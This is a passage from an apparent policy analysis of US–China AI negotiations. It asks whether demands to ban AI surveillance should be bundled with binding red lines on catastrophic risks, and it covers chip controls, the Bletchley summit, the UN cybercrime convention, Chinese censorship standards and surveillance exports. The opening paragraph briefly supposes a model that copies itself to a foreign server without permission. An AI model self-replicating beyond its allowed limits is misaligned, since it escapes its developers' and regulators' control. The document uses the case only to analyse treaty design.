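To see how far this falls short of a red line, suppose that a model at a Chinese company copies itself to a server abroad without anyone's permission. By Xi's principle, this should not have happened. If the incident channel is working and Beijing thinks the incident serious enough, an official might warn Washington. Under a binding red line on self-replication, the company would have had to show before release that the model wouldn't do this, inspectors could have examined the evidence, and deploying the model anyway would have been a violation. The four commitments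 compare as follows:

| | Identifies a specific danger | Legally binding | Outsiders can check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi's principle of human control | No | No | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Yes | No | No |
| Incident channel | Not yet | No | No |
| Verified red line | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A ban on AI help with weapons would require governments to define what counts as help and choose a test for it. A test realistic enough to be useful might itself contain dangerous knowledge, so each government would hesitate to share it with the other. Washington and Beijing would first have to compare how they test models, which they have only planned to do.

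Premise 1, that Beijing would accept binding catastrophic red lines offered alone, therefore remains untested, since there is no public sign that Washington has proposed any. Beijing's public statements make acceptance somewhat more likely than if Chinese officials dismissed these risks. But while the American president opposes safeguards, Xi can ask for them without revealing which ones he would accept for Chinese companies.

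### Other things in the way

American reluctance to regulate is probably the largest obstacle, because it could prevent a binding agreement even if China wanted one. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that he thought could constrain the technology (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Taking surveillance out of a treaty would not address this objection.

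Trump's position is less settled than these remarks suggest. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasted his public rejection of guardrails with what his officials were discussing. After Shenzhen, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). He may object more to worldwide regulation than to a bilateral deal. If so, a narrow agreement with China has a better chance than the global text that campaigners want.

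Fear of falling behind comes second, and it affects both governments. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. China would worry that a limit makes its disadvantage permanent. Beijing reasons this way about nuclear weapons, and has consistently refused three-way talks on reducing them because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones. On the day Xi asked for coordination on AI, he, Trump and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought, but they announced no arms-control talks.

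This fear should affect some red lines more than others. A company can stop its model from explaining how to grow a pathogen and still have a model that writes software well. A ban on systems that significantly improve themselves without human authorisation could slow AI research, and a government that thought it was behind would suspect the other of trying to keep it behind. Negotiators who want an early agreement would probably do better to start with red lines on weapons.

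Washington uses chip controls to try to keep its lead in AI. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened them again, partly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres. The summit still went ahead, and Xi asked for coordination on AI safety. The dispute therefore hasn't prevented talks, although it may well limit what they can achieve. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that the two sides might begin with something easy to build trust.

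Chips also bear on whether any concession could persuade China to accept a surveillance ban. Washington already licenses sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as the company's second-tier AI chip. He said Chinese orders had been few because China was trying to develop its own chips. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus in China that more American restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. If both are right, offering access to the H200 would do little to persuade China. Offering Nvidia's best chips might do more, but would also give up more of the lead Washington wants to protect.

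Verification would become a bigger problem if the two governments decided they wanted a ban. They haven't yet agreed which incidents to report, and sharing a report is much easier than letting a foreign inspector examine an unreleased model. An inspector could learn how the model works as well as whether it is safe, so a government that fears falling behind has a reason to refuse inspection even if it intends to comply with the ban.

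Mistrust makes that refusal more likely. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that the White House had accused Chinese entities, in a memo, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Chinese commentators wrote that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Mistrust is still a lesser obstacle than the others. Governments sometimes sign agreements because they distrust each other, as Nixon and Brezhnev did in 1972, though they need a way to check compliance.

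The two governments may also mean different things by "AI safety". Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Chinese policy on AI security includes control of what people can read. Rules that Beijing issued in 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The two sides could therefore disagree about whether a joint list of major AI risks should include political speech. This is probably the smallest of the obstacles, since they can avoid it by listing particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, instead of promising "safety" in general. Beijing could cite a general promise as a reason to monitor what people ask chatbots.

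None of these obstacles depends on surveillance, so they count against the second half of premise 4, the claim that nothing else would have blocked the deal. The first two seem strong enough to have blocked it by themselves in 2026.

### Sanctions on surveillance companies

Surveillance enters the relationship through American trade restrictions. On 7 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell them American technology. Twenty were police bodies in Xinjiang. The other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek. The department accused them of involvement in repression, mass detention and "high-technology surveillance" of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

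Beijing denied the abuses and told Washington to stop interfering in its internal affairs. But that same week a Chinese vice-premier came to Washington for trade talks, and on 11 October Trump announced the first phase of a trade deal, which the two governments signed in January 2020. Beijing was able to treat an American attack on its surveillance separately from the trade deal.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to criticise Chinese surveillance while negotiating about catastrophic risks, and it suggests that the Brookings warning about a "cul-de-sac" may be too pessimistic. It is weaker evidence that the two issues could be bundled into one agreement. Washington didn't need Beijing's consent to restrict American exports, and Beijing didn't have to change its policing to get the trade deal, but a surveillance ban would require China to agree to the ban itself.

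The sanctions also make chips an awkward concession. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, it cited both human-rights abuses and military uses. If Washington offered those chips in return for a surveillance ban, it would give up a control it had justified partly by surveillance. It could defend the exchange only if it trusted Beijing to keep the ban.

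Washington could instead offer to remove some of the surveillance companies from the list. Each point that the West gives up should be worth as many points as possible to China (a high *r*, in the terms used earlier). Delisting a camera maker would probably do less to speed up advanced AI than selling China better chips, so someone worried about catastrophic risks would give up less. Some Chinese companies would then have a commercial reason to support limits on surveillance, as exporters supported farm reform in Davis's cases. Delisting SenseTime would be a poor offer, because it develops AI models as well as surveillance software.

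Beijing might not want this exchange. The companies have had years to find other suppliers and customers, and a real ban would lose them the police, a large customer. Removing a company from the list before it had changed its conduct would also look like a reward for waiting. Neither government appears to have proposed such a trade, so it is not yet evidence for or against the first half of premise 4, that no concession would work.

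### What the missing demand can show

The 2026 talks are the closest thing to a test of the argument against bundling surveillance bans with catastrophic AI red lines. One side left out the surveillance demand, and the result was a dialogue, an incident channel with unpublished rules, and an understanding about military AI that only Washington has described. Leaving out surveillance was clearly not enough to produce catastrophic red lines.

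This does not show that adding a surveillance ban would be harmless. The talks would have gone the same way even if surveillance were a second obstacle to agreement, behind American reluctance, and it could still be one.

There is also no proper comparison case, which would be a second set of talks, with the same leaders and the same disputes, in which Washington did demand a ban. The Geneva talks come closest, because American officials there complained about Chinese misuse of AI. But they did not propose a rule, and by 2026 the US president, the trade dispute and the technology had all changed.

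The current series of US–China AI talks began only in September. American and Soviet negotiators began their arms talks in November 1969 and reached agreements two and a half years later, in May 1972. About as much time has passed since the Geneva meeting, but the US and China held no AI talks for most of that time. A sceptic can reasonably count the slow start against premise 1, while someone more hopeful can reply that a red line would first need a channel and shared testing methods.

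Even someone who doubts that the US will sign could agree that surveillance should be left out. In the formula from the beginning, American reluctance may lower the chances of the short agreement (*p*) and the whole package (*q*) in the same proportion. The same choice would still be better, but by a smaller margin. Suppose the catastrophic red lines are worth 10 (*C*), the surveillance ban is worth 4 (*S*) and the harm of silence is 2 (*L*). With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, leaving surveillance out is better by 3.6 points. If both chances fall to an eighth of those values, to 0.1 and 0.025, the margin falls to 0.45.

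These numbers are invented, but they fit the position at the end of 2026 fairly well. Including surveillance will make only a small difference until both governments are willing to accept some binding limit. Campaigners who care mainly about catastrophic risks would gain more from raising *p* than from winning the argument over surveillance, though those who care mainly about surveillance can fairly object that leaving it out of these talks has so far achieved very little.

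The same evidence has different implications for a bilateral deal and a global one. Washington and Beijing might agree to report incidents, and later to test whether models can help people build weapons, without holding a conference where rights groups and other governments could propose a surveillance clause. Surveillance would then be left out because of the format of the talks, without anyone having decided to exclude it.

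Washington could learn much more by making a specific offer, such as proposing that both governments require their developers to test new models for help with biological weapons before release and to share a summary of the results. This would not restrict the police in either country or slow research much. A refusal from Beijing would make premise 1 much less plausible, and surveillance could not explain the refusal. If Beijing accepted and kept its promise, premise 1 would look much stronger, and the effect of adding a surveillance clause would become a practical question. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

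## Objections to AI agreements with China that are silent on surveillance

Neither government mentioned surveillance when it announced the US–China AI dialogue in September 2026. Some human-rights advocates raise the legitimation objection to this kind of silence. They usually mean one or more of four things:

- An agreement signals approval of how Beijing uses AI.
- "AI safety" comes to include protecting the Communist Party's ideology.
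- Talks about catastrophes draw attention away from human rights.
- Technical cooperation makes repressive systems work better.

Careful drafting could prevent some of these harms, but others could occur even if the talks never produced an agreement.

### Britain's invitation to Bletchley

Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The week before it opened, former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Rishi Sunak asking him to withdraw the invitation. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* reports that her main reasons were that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people and that "no reasonable person" would expect it to abide by anything the summit agreed.

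Her second reason, that Beijing breaks whatever it signs, has little to do with approval. If she is right, catastrophic red lines would be worth little even on their own, and Beijing would break a surveillance ban too.

Sunak answered critics of the invitation to China in a speech, reported in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023). He said there could be "no serious strategy for AI" that didn't at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

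In September, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, predicted in the Taipei Times (2023) that Britain's summit could no longer address governments' use of AI for domestic surveillance if China attended. She called the choice a trade-off, because any global approach without China would have only a limited impact, and she didn't ask Britain to exclude China.

China attended the Bletchley summit and signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, Britain, the EU and 25 other countries. A British government statement describes the declaration as a first shared understanding of "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced models, and its risks. The declaration doesn't mention surveillance, as Bradford predicted, but China's presence may not have been the reason. British ministers were urging police to use more facial recognition at the time, so a summit without China might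 have avoided the subject too.

The invitation did not stop Britain from criticising China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) notes that the same government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" and had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G networks. Given that record, few people could have mistaken the invitation for approval of Chinese policing.

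Beijing did gain something from attending, however. A year later, *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) noted that Chinese leaders had repeatedly praised Bletchley's role in international AI governance. They probably valued being consulted as a leading AI power. That standing may help Beijing to dismiss its critics, even though it isn't approval of China's surveillance.

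### Missiles and models

A common reply to the objection that an agreement would legitimize Chinese surveillance is that arms control with Moscow in 1972 did not endorse Soviet prisons. MR Online, a socialist magazine, applied the same reasoning to the Bletchley summit, arguing that it would have been absurd to exclude the Soviet Union from early discussions of nuclear energy.

The precedent of missile treaties with the Soviet Union is a good reply to the objection that signing anything with a repressive government endorses it. But AI, unlike ballistic missiles, can be used to watch dissidents, and the Chinese police use it that way. If an international body certified a Chinese language model as "safe" and the police then used it to read Uyghurs' private messages, Beijing could cite the certificate when foreign governments complained. This would be harder if the certificate covered only the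 model's ability to help someone make a pathogen.

An agreement on named dangers implies less approval of other uses of AI than a general promise of safe AI does. The drafters could also state that the agreement does not imply approval of any other use. The recent UN treaty on cybercrime contains a similar statement, but it did not satisfy the treaty's critics.

### A treaty that requires surveillance powers

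Russia initiated the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed by early December 2026, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members. The United States had not signed. The treaty needs 40 ratifications to take effect and had three.

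The convention requires governments to have broad powers to collect electronic evidence, and to share it with foreign investigators of any "serious crime", meaning any offence for which a country's own law allows a prison sentence of at least four years. Human Rights Watch's *UN Treaty Signing Highlights Vietnam's Curb on Online Dissent* (2025) illustrates the danger with the case of Huy Duc, a Vietnamese journalist. In June 2024 he wrote on social media about the growing power of the police, who arrested him days later. A court sentenced him to 30 months under a law against "abusing" democratic freedoms that carries up to seven years.

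Since seven years is more than four, Vietnam could ask other countries for evidence in a case like this, such as someone's payments, search results or IP addresses. Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the Vietnamese courts didn't need this help to convict Huy Duc. Other governments may also refuse a request that amounts to political persecution, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*. But a government that persecutes its own critics has little reason to refuse such a request.

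Critics of the UN cybercrime treaty argue that it legitimizes repression. In *The UN Cybercrime Treaty* (2025), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington, accuses Russia and China of using the United Nations as "legal cover" and of drawing democracies into complicity with repression. In the *GNI Statement on the UNCC ahead of the Signing Ceremony* (2025), the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and rights groups, calls the treaty a "permission structure" for surveillance and prosecution of human-rights defenders abroad.

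These are forecasts, since the cybercrime convention has not taken effect. They also concern a different kind of agreement, because the convention obliges governments to have surveillance powers. It doesn't require mass surveillance. As Meduza explains, a government need only be able to act on individual requests, such as a request to monitor a particular user. A ban on AI help with biological weapons would give the police no new powers unless it also required companies to monitor their customers, which the scientists' London declaration recommends.

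The convention also shows the limits of a disclaimer. Article 6(2) states that nothing in the treaty permits governments to suppress human rights. The UN human rights office, OHCHR, supported the clause as an extra layer of protection. But Human Rights Watch's *Comments on the Updated Draft Text of the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2024) called the draft "fundamentally flawed", because its scope was too broad and its safeguards too weak. A disclaimer can do little to limit powers that the rest of a treaty requires. It should work better in an AI agreement that gives the police no powers, because it would only have to prevent a misunderstanding.

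### A second attempt through a protocol

During negotiations on the UN Cybercrime Convention, China proposed making the "dissemination of false information" a crime, according to The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’*. Russia wanted the treaty to cover extremism and "discrediting the authorities". The final text included neither proposal. But the General Assembly asked the negotiating committee to draft a protocol that could add more crimes, as Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* explains.

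China tried again in August 2026 with a proposal for a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that the proposal would criminalise deliberately using AI to spread false information. It could also make companies liable for providing advertising, technical support or payment services if they should have known that a customer was using them for crime. Russia's draft is broader and covers extremism and offences involving "historical content".

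A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand have urged restraint, and the United States calls the exercise premature. Britain wants proof that no treaty, including the convention, already covers a problem before governments create a new crime.

Campaigners who favour staging hope that a later stage would add protection from surveillance. In this case, China and Russia are using a later stage to ask for more control over speech. An AI agreement that left its later stages open could give Beijing the same opportunity, particularly if the parties had promised only to extend their cooperation on "safety".

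### What Chinese safety standards test for

After Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to cooperate on AI guardrails, the human-rights researcher Yaqiu Wang warned in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (June 2026) that the Chinese government treats ideological control and regime security as "core" to AI safety. China's testing rules support her claim.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined a standard that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in 2025. The standard requires developers to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, in every language their service supports, and to update them at least once a month. Some of these risks would worry regulators anywhere, but the list begins with violations of "core socialist values", including "undermining national unity and social stability".

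One of the main bodies behind the standard helped to write a set of sample questions that illustrate how it applies in practice. In these questions, advocacy for human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security. Academic research or public artwork can also count as a form of "terrorism and extremism".

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe another rule, which requires developers to check 4,000 items from each source of training data. If more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information, including criticism of the party that the censors forbid, the developer can't use the source. Developers must also suspend users who repeatedly try to make a model produce forbidden answers.

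The China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and described the government's own work to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also promoted official ones. The test was small, but the answers are what one would expect given the standard.

Zhipu's chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing the year before. A company can sincerely oppose AI-designed weapons and also censor its chatbot, but the two commitments don't have equal force. Chinese companies must register a model with the Cyberspace Administration and meet its standards before they offer it to the public, while the Shanghai AI Laboratory's red lines on biological threats and self-replication are voluntary.

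If an agreement between Washington and Beijing left "safety" undefined, Beijing could apply its own wider meaning of the word. For example, the new channel for AI incidents might cover any "serious safety incident". If an American model then told Chinese users how to organise a protest, Beijing could report this as an incident under its own standards and ask Washington to act. American officials would refuse, but they would then be arguing about political speech in a channel meant for models that escape control.

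Naming the dangers would mostly prevent this, though even a specific list could go wrong. A red line against AI that "helps terrorists" would depend on who counts as a terrorist, and the sample questions show how far Chinese authorities can stretch the term. A red line against AI that helps anyone make a biological weapon avoids the problem because it describes an act. Singer, who favours cooperation with China on risks of mass casualties, would exclude Chinese rules about AI-generated content from that cooperation. The China Media Project also thinks scientists and policymakers are right to discuss catastrophic risks with China, as long as they don't assume that both sides mean the same thing by "safety".

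### Who speaks for China

Wang also worries that Beijing will present its own priorities as those of the whole country. American officials negotiate under pressure from courts, companies, journalists and campaign groups. Chinese officials face no comparable pressure, because their government has dismantled most independent groups and punishes critics.

One of these critics is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, who objected to facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. More recently she warned that a proposed national digital identity system would greatly expand state control. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account. Wang fears that if negotiators assume that Beijing's priorities cover all of China's concerns, they will strengthen the system that silences people like Lao.

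It is harder to show that AI talks cause governments to neglect human rights. In 2024 Singer wrote that Britain's review of its relations with China was "unlikely to touch sensitive issues like human rights", and recommended AI safety as a subject on which progress was possible. Singer also expected the review to avoid Chinese investment in infrastructure and Chinese influence operations, which suggests that Britain was avoiding difficult subjects in general rather than neglecting human rights because of AI.

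The cybercrime convention is a clearer example of how attention can shift. Governments still disagree about the rules for its future conferences, and Anjum and Abdalla report that some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. Under such a rule, a rights group might be able to attend but not discuss Huy Duc's imprisonment in Vietnam. A private dialogue between two governments gives outside groups even less chance to speak.

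AI talks can also draw attention to human rights. Wang wrote her article because Washington and Beijing were about to negotiate, and the Human Rights Foundation used it to publicise Chinese censorship a week later. The effect probably depends on whether officials raise surveillance elsewhere while the talks continue.

The formula for leaving surveillance out counts the harm of silence only if governments reach an agreement. But if talks that never mention surveillance distract from it, they do harm even when they fail. In the earlier numerical example, leaving surveillance out was better by 0.45 points when agreement was unlikely and by 3.6 points when it was likely. Including surveillance would be the better choice if the distraction did more harm than that margin. The objection is therefore strongest when talks are unlikely to succeed, as in 2026.

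Supporters of talks can reply that an engineered pandemic would also kill people living under surveillance. Preventing one is worth as much to a Uyghur in Xinjiang as to anyone in London, and Wang herself calls some cooperation on catastrophic risks "necessary". This is a good reason to value the catastrophic red lines highly, but justifying silence about surveillance everywhere else would require evidence that Beijing would otherwise refuse to talk.

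### Technical help for the police

Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic argue in FDD's *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) that Beijing would exploit cooperation on AI safety. They expect it to demand access to American technology in return, break its promises, and shape international norms so that they permit its human-rights abuses. Their main precedent is a 2006 agreement that put a reactor design by the American company Westinghouse at the centre of China's nuclear power programme. Entities tied to the Chinese government stole the company's technical data over the following decade, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

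The Westinghouse case shows the risk of commercial theft, but it doesn't show that technical cooperation strengthens repression. To judge whether it does, one has to consider what the Chinese authorities would learn from each kind of exchange.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) assesses the risk that cooperating with a rival in four areas of research would advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information or create an opportunity for sabotage. It concludes that rivals could more easily work together on verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and shared protocols than on infrastructure or tests of what models can do.

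Such limited exchanges have precedents. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear explosions. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries could photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution.

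Bucknall and colleagues considered four dangers, but domestic repression was not among them. Adding it would change some of the results. The last column below is an inference from what each technique does.

| Subject of cooperation | Difficulty for rivals, according to Bucknall and colleagues | Possible use in repression |
|---|---|---|
| Checking how much computing power a developer used | Lower | None obvious |
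| Defining an AI incident | Lower | Some, if the definition covers political speech |
| Marking AI-generated media so that people can trace its origin | Lower | Finding out who made a banned video |
| Testing whether a model helps people build weapons | Higher | Little |
| Training models to refuse certain requests | Not assessed | Censorship |

Marking AI-generated media seems unlikely to help a rival catch up, but it could aid censorship. Weapons tests may reveal military secrets, though they would be of little use to police monitoring dissidents. Governments worried about both helping a rival and aiding repression could start with checks on computing power, which pose little risk of either.

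Training models to refuse requests is the most awkward area for cooperation, because the same methods can stop a model from explaining how to grow a pathogen or from discussing the Tiananmen Square killings. But Chinese developers already use these methods for censorship, and researchers publish much of the work on them openly. American and Chinese researchers also write more papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Official talks would probably add little to what Chinese censors can already do.

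Talks on AI safety would also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to former American officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Singer recommends that Britain review each technical exchange in advance to make sure it wouldn't improve China's AI. The review could also cover whether the exchange would help China's police.

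### What the objectors ask for

Truss wanted Britain to withdraw its invitation to China. De la Bruyère and Picarsic come close to rejecting cooperation altogether, arguing that it should be "earned, not assumed" and that democracies should decide the world's norms for AI. Most other objectors ask for less. Wang wants American officials to negotiate with a clear understanding of how the Chinese state controls debate, and the Human Rights Foundation asks for "clear-eyed caution". Neither asks Washington to end the talks or to put a surveillance ban in the agreement.

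The rights groups took a harder position on the cybercrime convention, because the treaty itself expands surveillance. In Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), 19 organisations urged governments not to sign or ratify it. They also set out what governments should do if they signed anyway:

- help foreign investigators only when the conduct is a crime in both countries
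- refuse requests that are likely to lead to human-rights violations
- publish how many requests they receive and how they respond
- speak out in Hanoi about repression in Vietnam and name other governments that do the same

The last of these requests could apply to the US–China talks. American officials could discuss biological weapons with their Chinese counterparts and publicly raise Lao Dongyan's case in the same week. This would reduce the risk that silence looks like approval, and it wouldn't require Beijing to sign anything about surveillance. Beijing might cancel a meeting in protest, but in 2019 it went ahead with a trade deal days after Washington sanctioned Chinese surveillance companies.

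## Countries that buy Chinese surveillance technology

Countries that buy Chinese surveillance technology might join Beijing in refusing a surveillance ban, since they may want to keep using it. By 2021 Chinese companies had sold AI surveillance systems to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies. Such countries are sometimes called "swing states" because they belong to neither the American nor the Chinese camp and their support could decide which AI rules become normal. If buyers also tend to side with China on AI rules, a surveillance ban could drive dozens of countries away from an agreement on catastrophic AI red lines.

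### Who buys from whom

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made the first well-known count in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), which found AI surveillance technology in 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. Just over half of the advanced democracies used the technology, a larger share than among autocracies. The index recorded only whether a country had the technology, so using it to find stolen cars counted the same as using it to track dissidents.

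Sheena Chestnut Greitens argued in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020) that conditions in the buying countries, as well as Beijing's ambitions, drive this trade. A mayor whose voters complain about robberies may choose a Chinese system because it is available and affordable, without any interest in how China governs.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed figures. The researchers started with the 1,300 sources in Feldstein's bibliography and confirmed that 313 described an actual deal. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company Feldstein named, and of the surveillance companies in a large financial database. Software extracted the details of each deal and a person checked them. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing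 countries. China had 250 deals and the United States 215. In "smart city" systems, the kind most often used to watch streets, China had 158 and Germany 124.

The average number of deals per buying country, among the 100 largest economies, was as follows:

| Supplier | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

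Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance technology from abroad as weak democracies and autocracies did. China supplied about a quarter of the deals in the latter group, and countries other than China and the United States supplied roughly two-thirds. A surveillance ban would therefore affect many buyers and sellers with no connection to China.

These numbers include only deals that companies announced, so they miss secret ones, and a small contract counts as much as a large one. The deals also vary widely in purpose. One is a Huawei "safe city" system in Laos. In another, China was the customer, and the German company Bosch supplied security equipment for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. A third is for an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets, which sounds like an ordinary criminal investigation that a ban on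 mass surveillance might not cover.

### What the buyers want it for

Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance deals with trade in other advanced products, such as robots and genetic technology, because a country that trades heavily with China will buy many things there. Relative to those products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to have sold surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy, while American exports showed no such difference.

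They also checked whether governments bought more in years of protest and other unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, weak democracies and autocracies were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to sign a Chinese deal that year. The estimate is only just statistically significant, and the measure of unrest is broad, counting news reports of threats and sanctions as well as riots. But they found no similar rise in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States.

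One of the 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought the most Chinese surveillance AI in times of unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. The researchers do not conclude that the cameras kept rulers in power, because a government that is tightening its control may buy cameras and weaken elections at the same time. Buying American systems during unrest was associated with a similar decline in the quality of elections, though that estimate is less certain. The decline may therefore depend more on the buyer's politics than on which country sold the system.

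The finding about unrest is the most discouraging for anyone drafting a ban, because it suggests that some governments want surveillance most when they feel threatened by their own people. Those governments would probably ask for a public order exception, as Beijing would.

Foreign aid does not seem to explain the purchases, since countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI. Restraint by American companies does not explain them either. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had announced limits on such sales, but China's exports already leaned towards weak democracies and autocracies before Microsoft announced the first limits in 2018. Beraja and colleagues could not test whether low prices or hidden subsidies explained the pattern.

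Beijing's commercial stake in this trade looks small. The median Chinese contract was worth $22.5 million, so 250 contracts at that price would total about $5.6 billion over 14 years. The true total could be several times higher, because the researchers knew the price of only one deal in twenty and a few very large contracts would raise the average. Even so, lost exports would give Beijing a much weaker reason to refuse a surveillance ban than losing the use of its own cameras would.

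### Kazakhstan, Kenya and Serbia

Buying Chinese surveillance technology is a poor guide to a government's other commitments, as three buyers with very different politics show. Kazakhstan is an autocracy that borders Xinjiang. After visiting the Chinese camera maker Hikvision in 2019, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told his officials that Kazakhstan should move in the same direction. The capital's camera network, Sergek, uses equipment from another Chinese company, Dahua. But in November 2025, Kazakhstan passed an AI law that borrows several prohibitions from the EU AI Act, including one on social scoring.

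Kenya holds competitive elections. From 2014, Huawei and the Kenyan phone company Safaricom built a police network of about 1,800 cameras in Nairobi and Mombasa. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 treats biometric data as sensitive but exempts processing necessary for national security. Kenya has often worked with Western governments in AI forums. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and in 2024 was the only African founding member of the American-led International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

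Serbia wants to join the European Union, and its data protection law follows the EU's. In 2019 its interior ministry announced that it would put about 1,000 Huawei cameras with facial recognition around Belgrade. The government published draft police laws in 2021 and 2022 that would have authorised live biometric surveillance, but withdrew both after rights groups objected. Serbia also belongs to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a group of mostly democratic governments hosted by the OECD, and held its 2024 summit in Belgrade.

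UN decisions on AI do not distinguish Kazakhstan, Kenya and Serbia from one another. All three adopted the UNESCO recommendation, as did every other member state, and the General Assembly passed its two AI resolutions of 2024 without a vote. A human-rights vote in October 2022 is more informative, but only about Kazakhstan, because Kenya and Serbia were not on the Human Rights Council at the time. Kazakhstan voted against holding a debate on a UN report about abuses in Xinjiang, and the council rejected the debate by 19 votes to 17. Kazakhstan borders China and had reasons to avoid offending it that have little to do with buying Chinese surveillance technology.

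In July 2026 all three governments joined the new AI organisation that China had proposed.

### Sovereignty in China's proposals

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a forum on China's overseas infrastructure programme. The version that China (2025) submitted to a UN commission gives equal weight to development and security. Under the Initiative, those who supply AI abroad should also respect other countries' sovereignty, follow their laws and accept their jurisdiction, as Wang explains in her study of Chinese AI diplomacy.

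This principle can support limits on surveillance. If Serbia forbids its police to use live facial recognition, a company that respects Serbian law must not help them use it. A government that wants a surveillance ban can therefore adopt one and cite Beijing's own principle against a Chinese supplier that violates the ban. The principle does not help people whose government does not want a ban, because it leaves the decision to that government.

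Premier Li Qiang presented the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, together with the proposal for a new organisation (Carnegie Endowment). The plan supports developing countries in pursuing AI "in line with their national conditions". Wang notes that it promises to safeguard privacy and data security but doesn't mention freedom of expression or access to information. She found similar language in statements by other groups that include China. BRICS leaders, for example, called digital sovereignty and the right to development key to governing AI.

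In the China–Africa action plan for 2025 to 2027, the African governments say they are ready to give China "firm support" on its core interests and major concerns. Beijing could well describe a surveillance ban as a threat to those interests and cite this written promise. African governments could reply that a rule that applied equally to every country was not an attack on China.

### The new organisation in Shanghai

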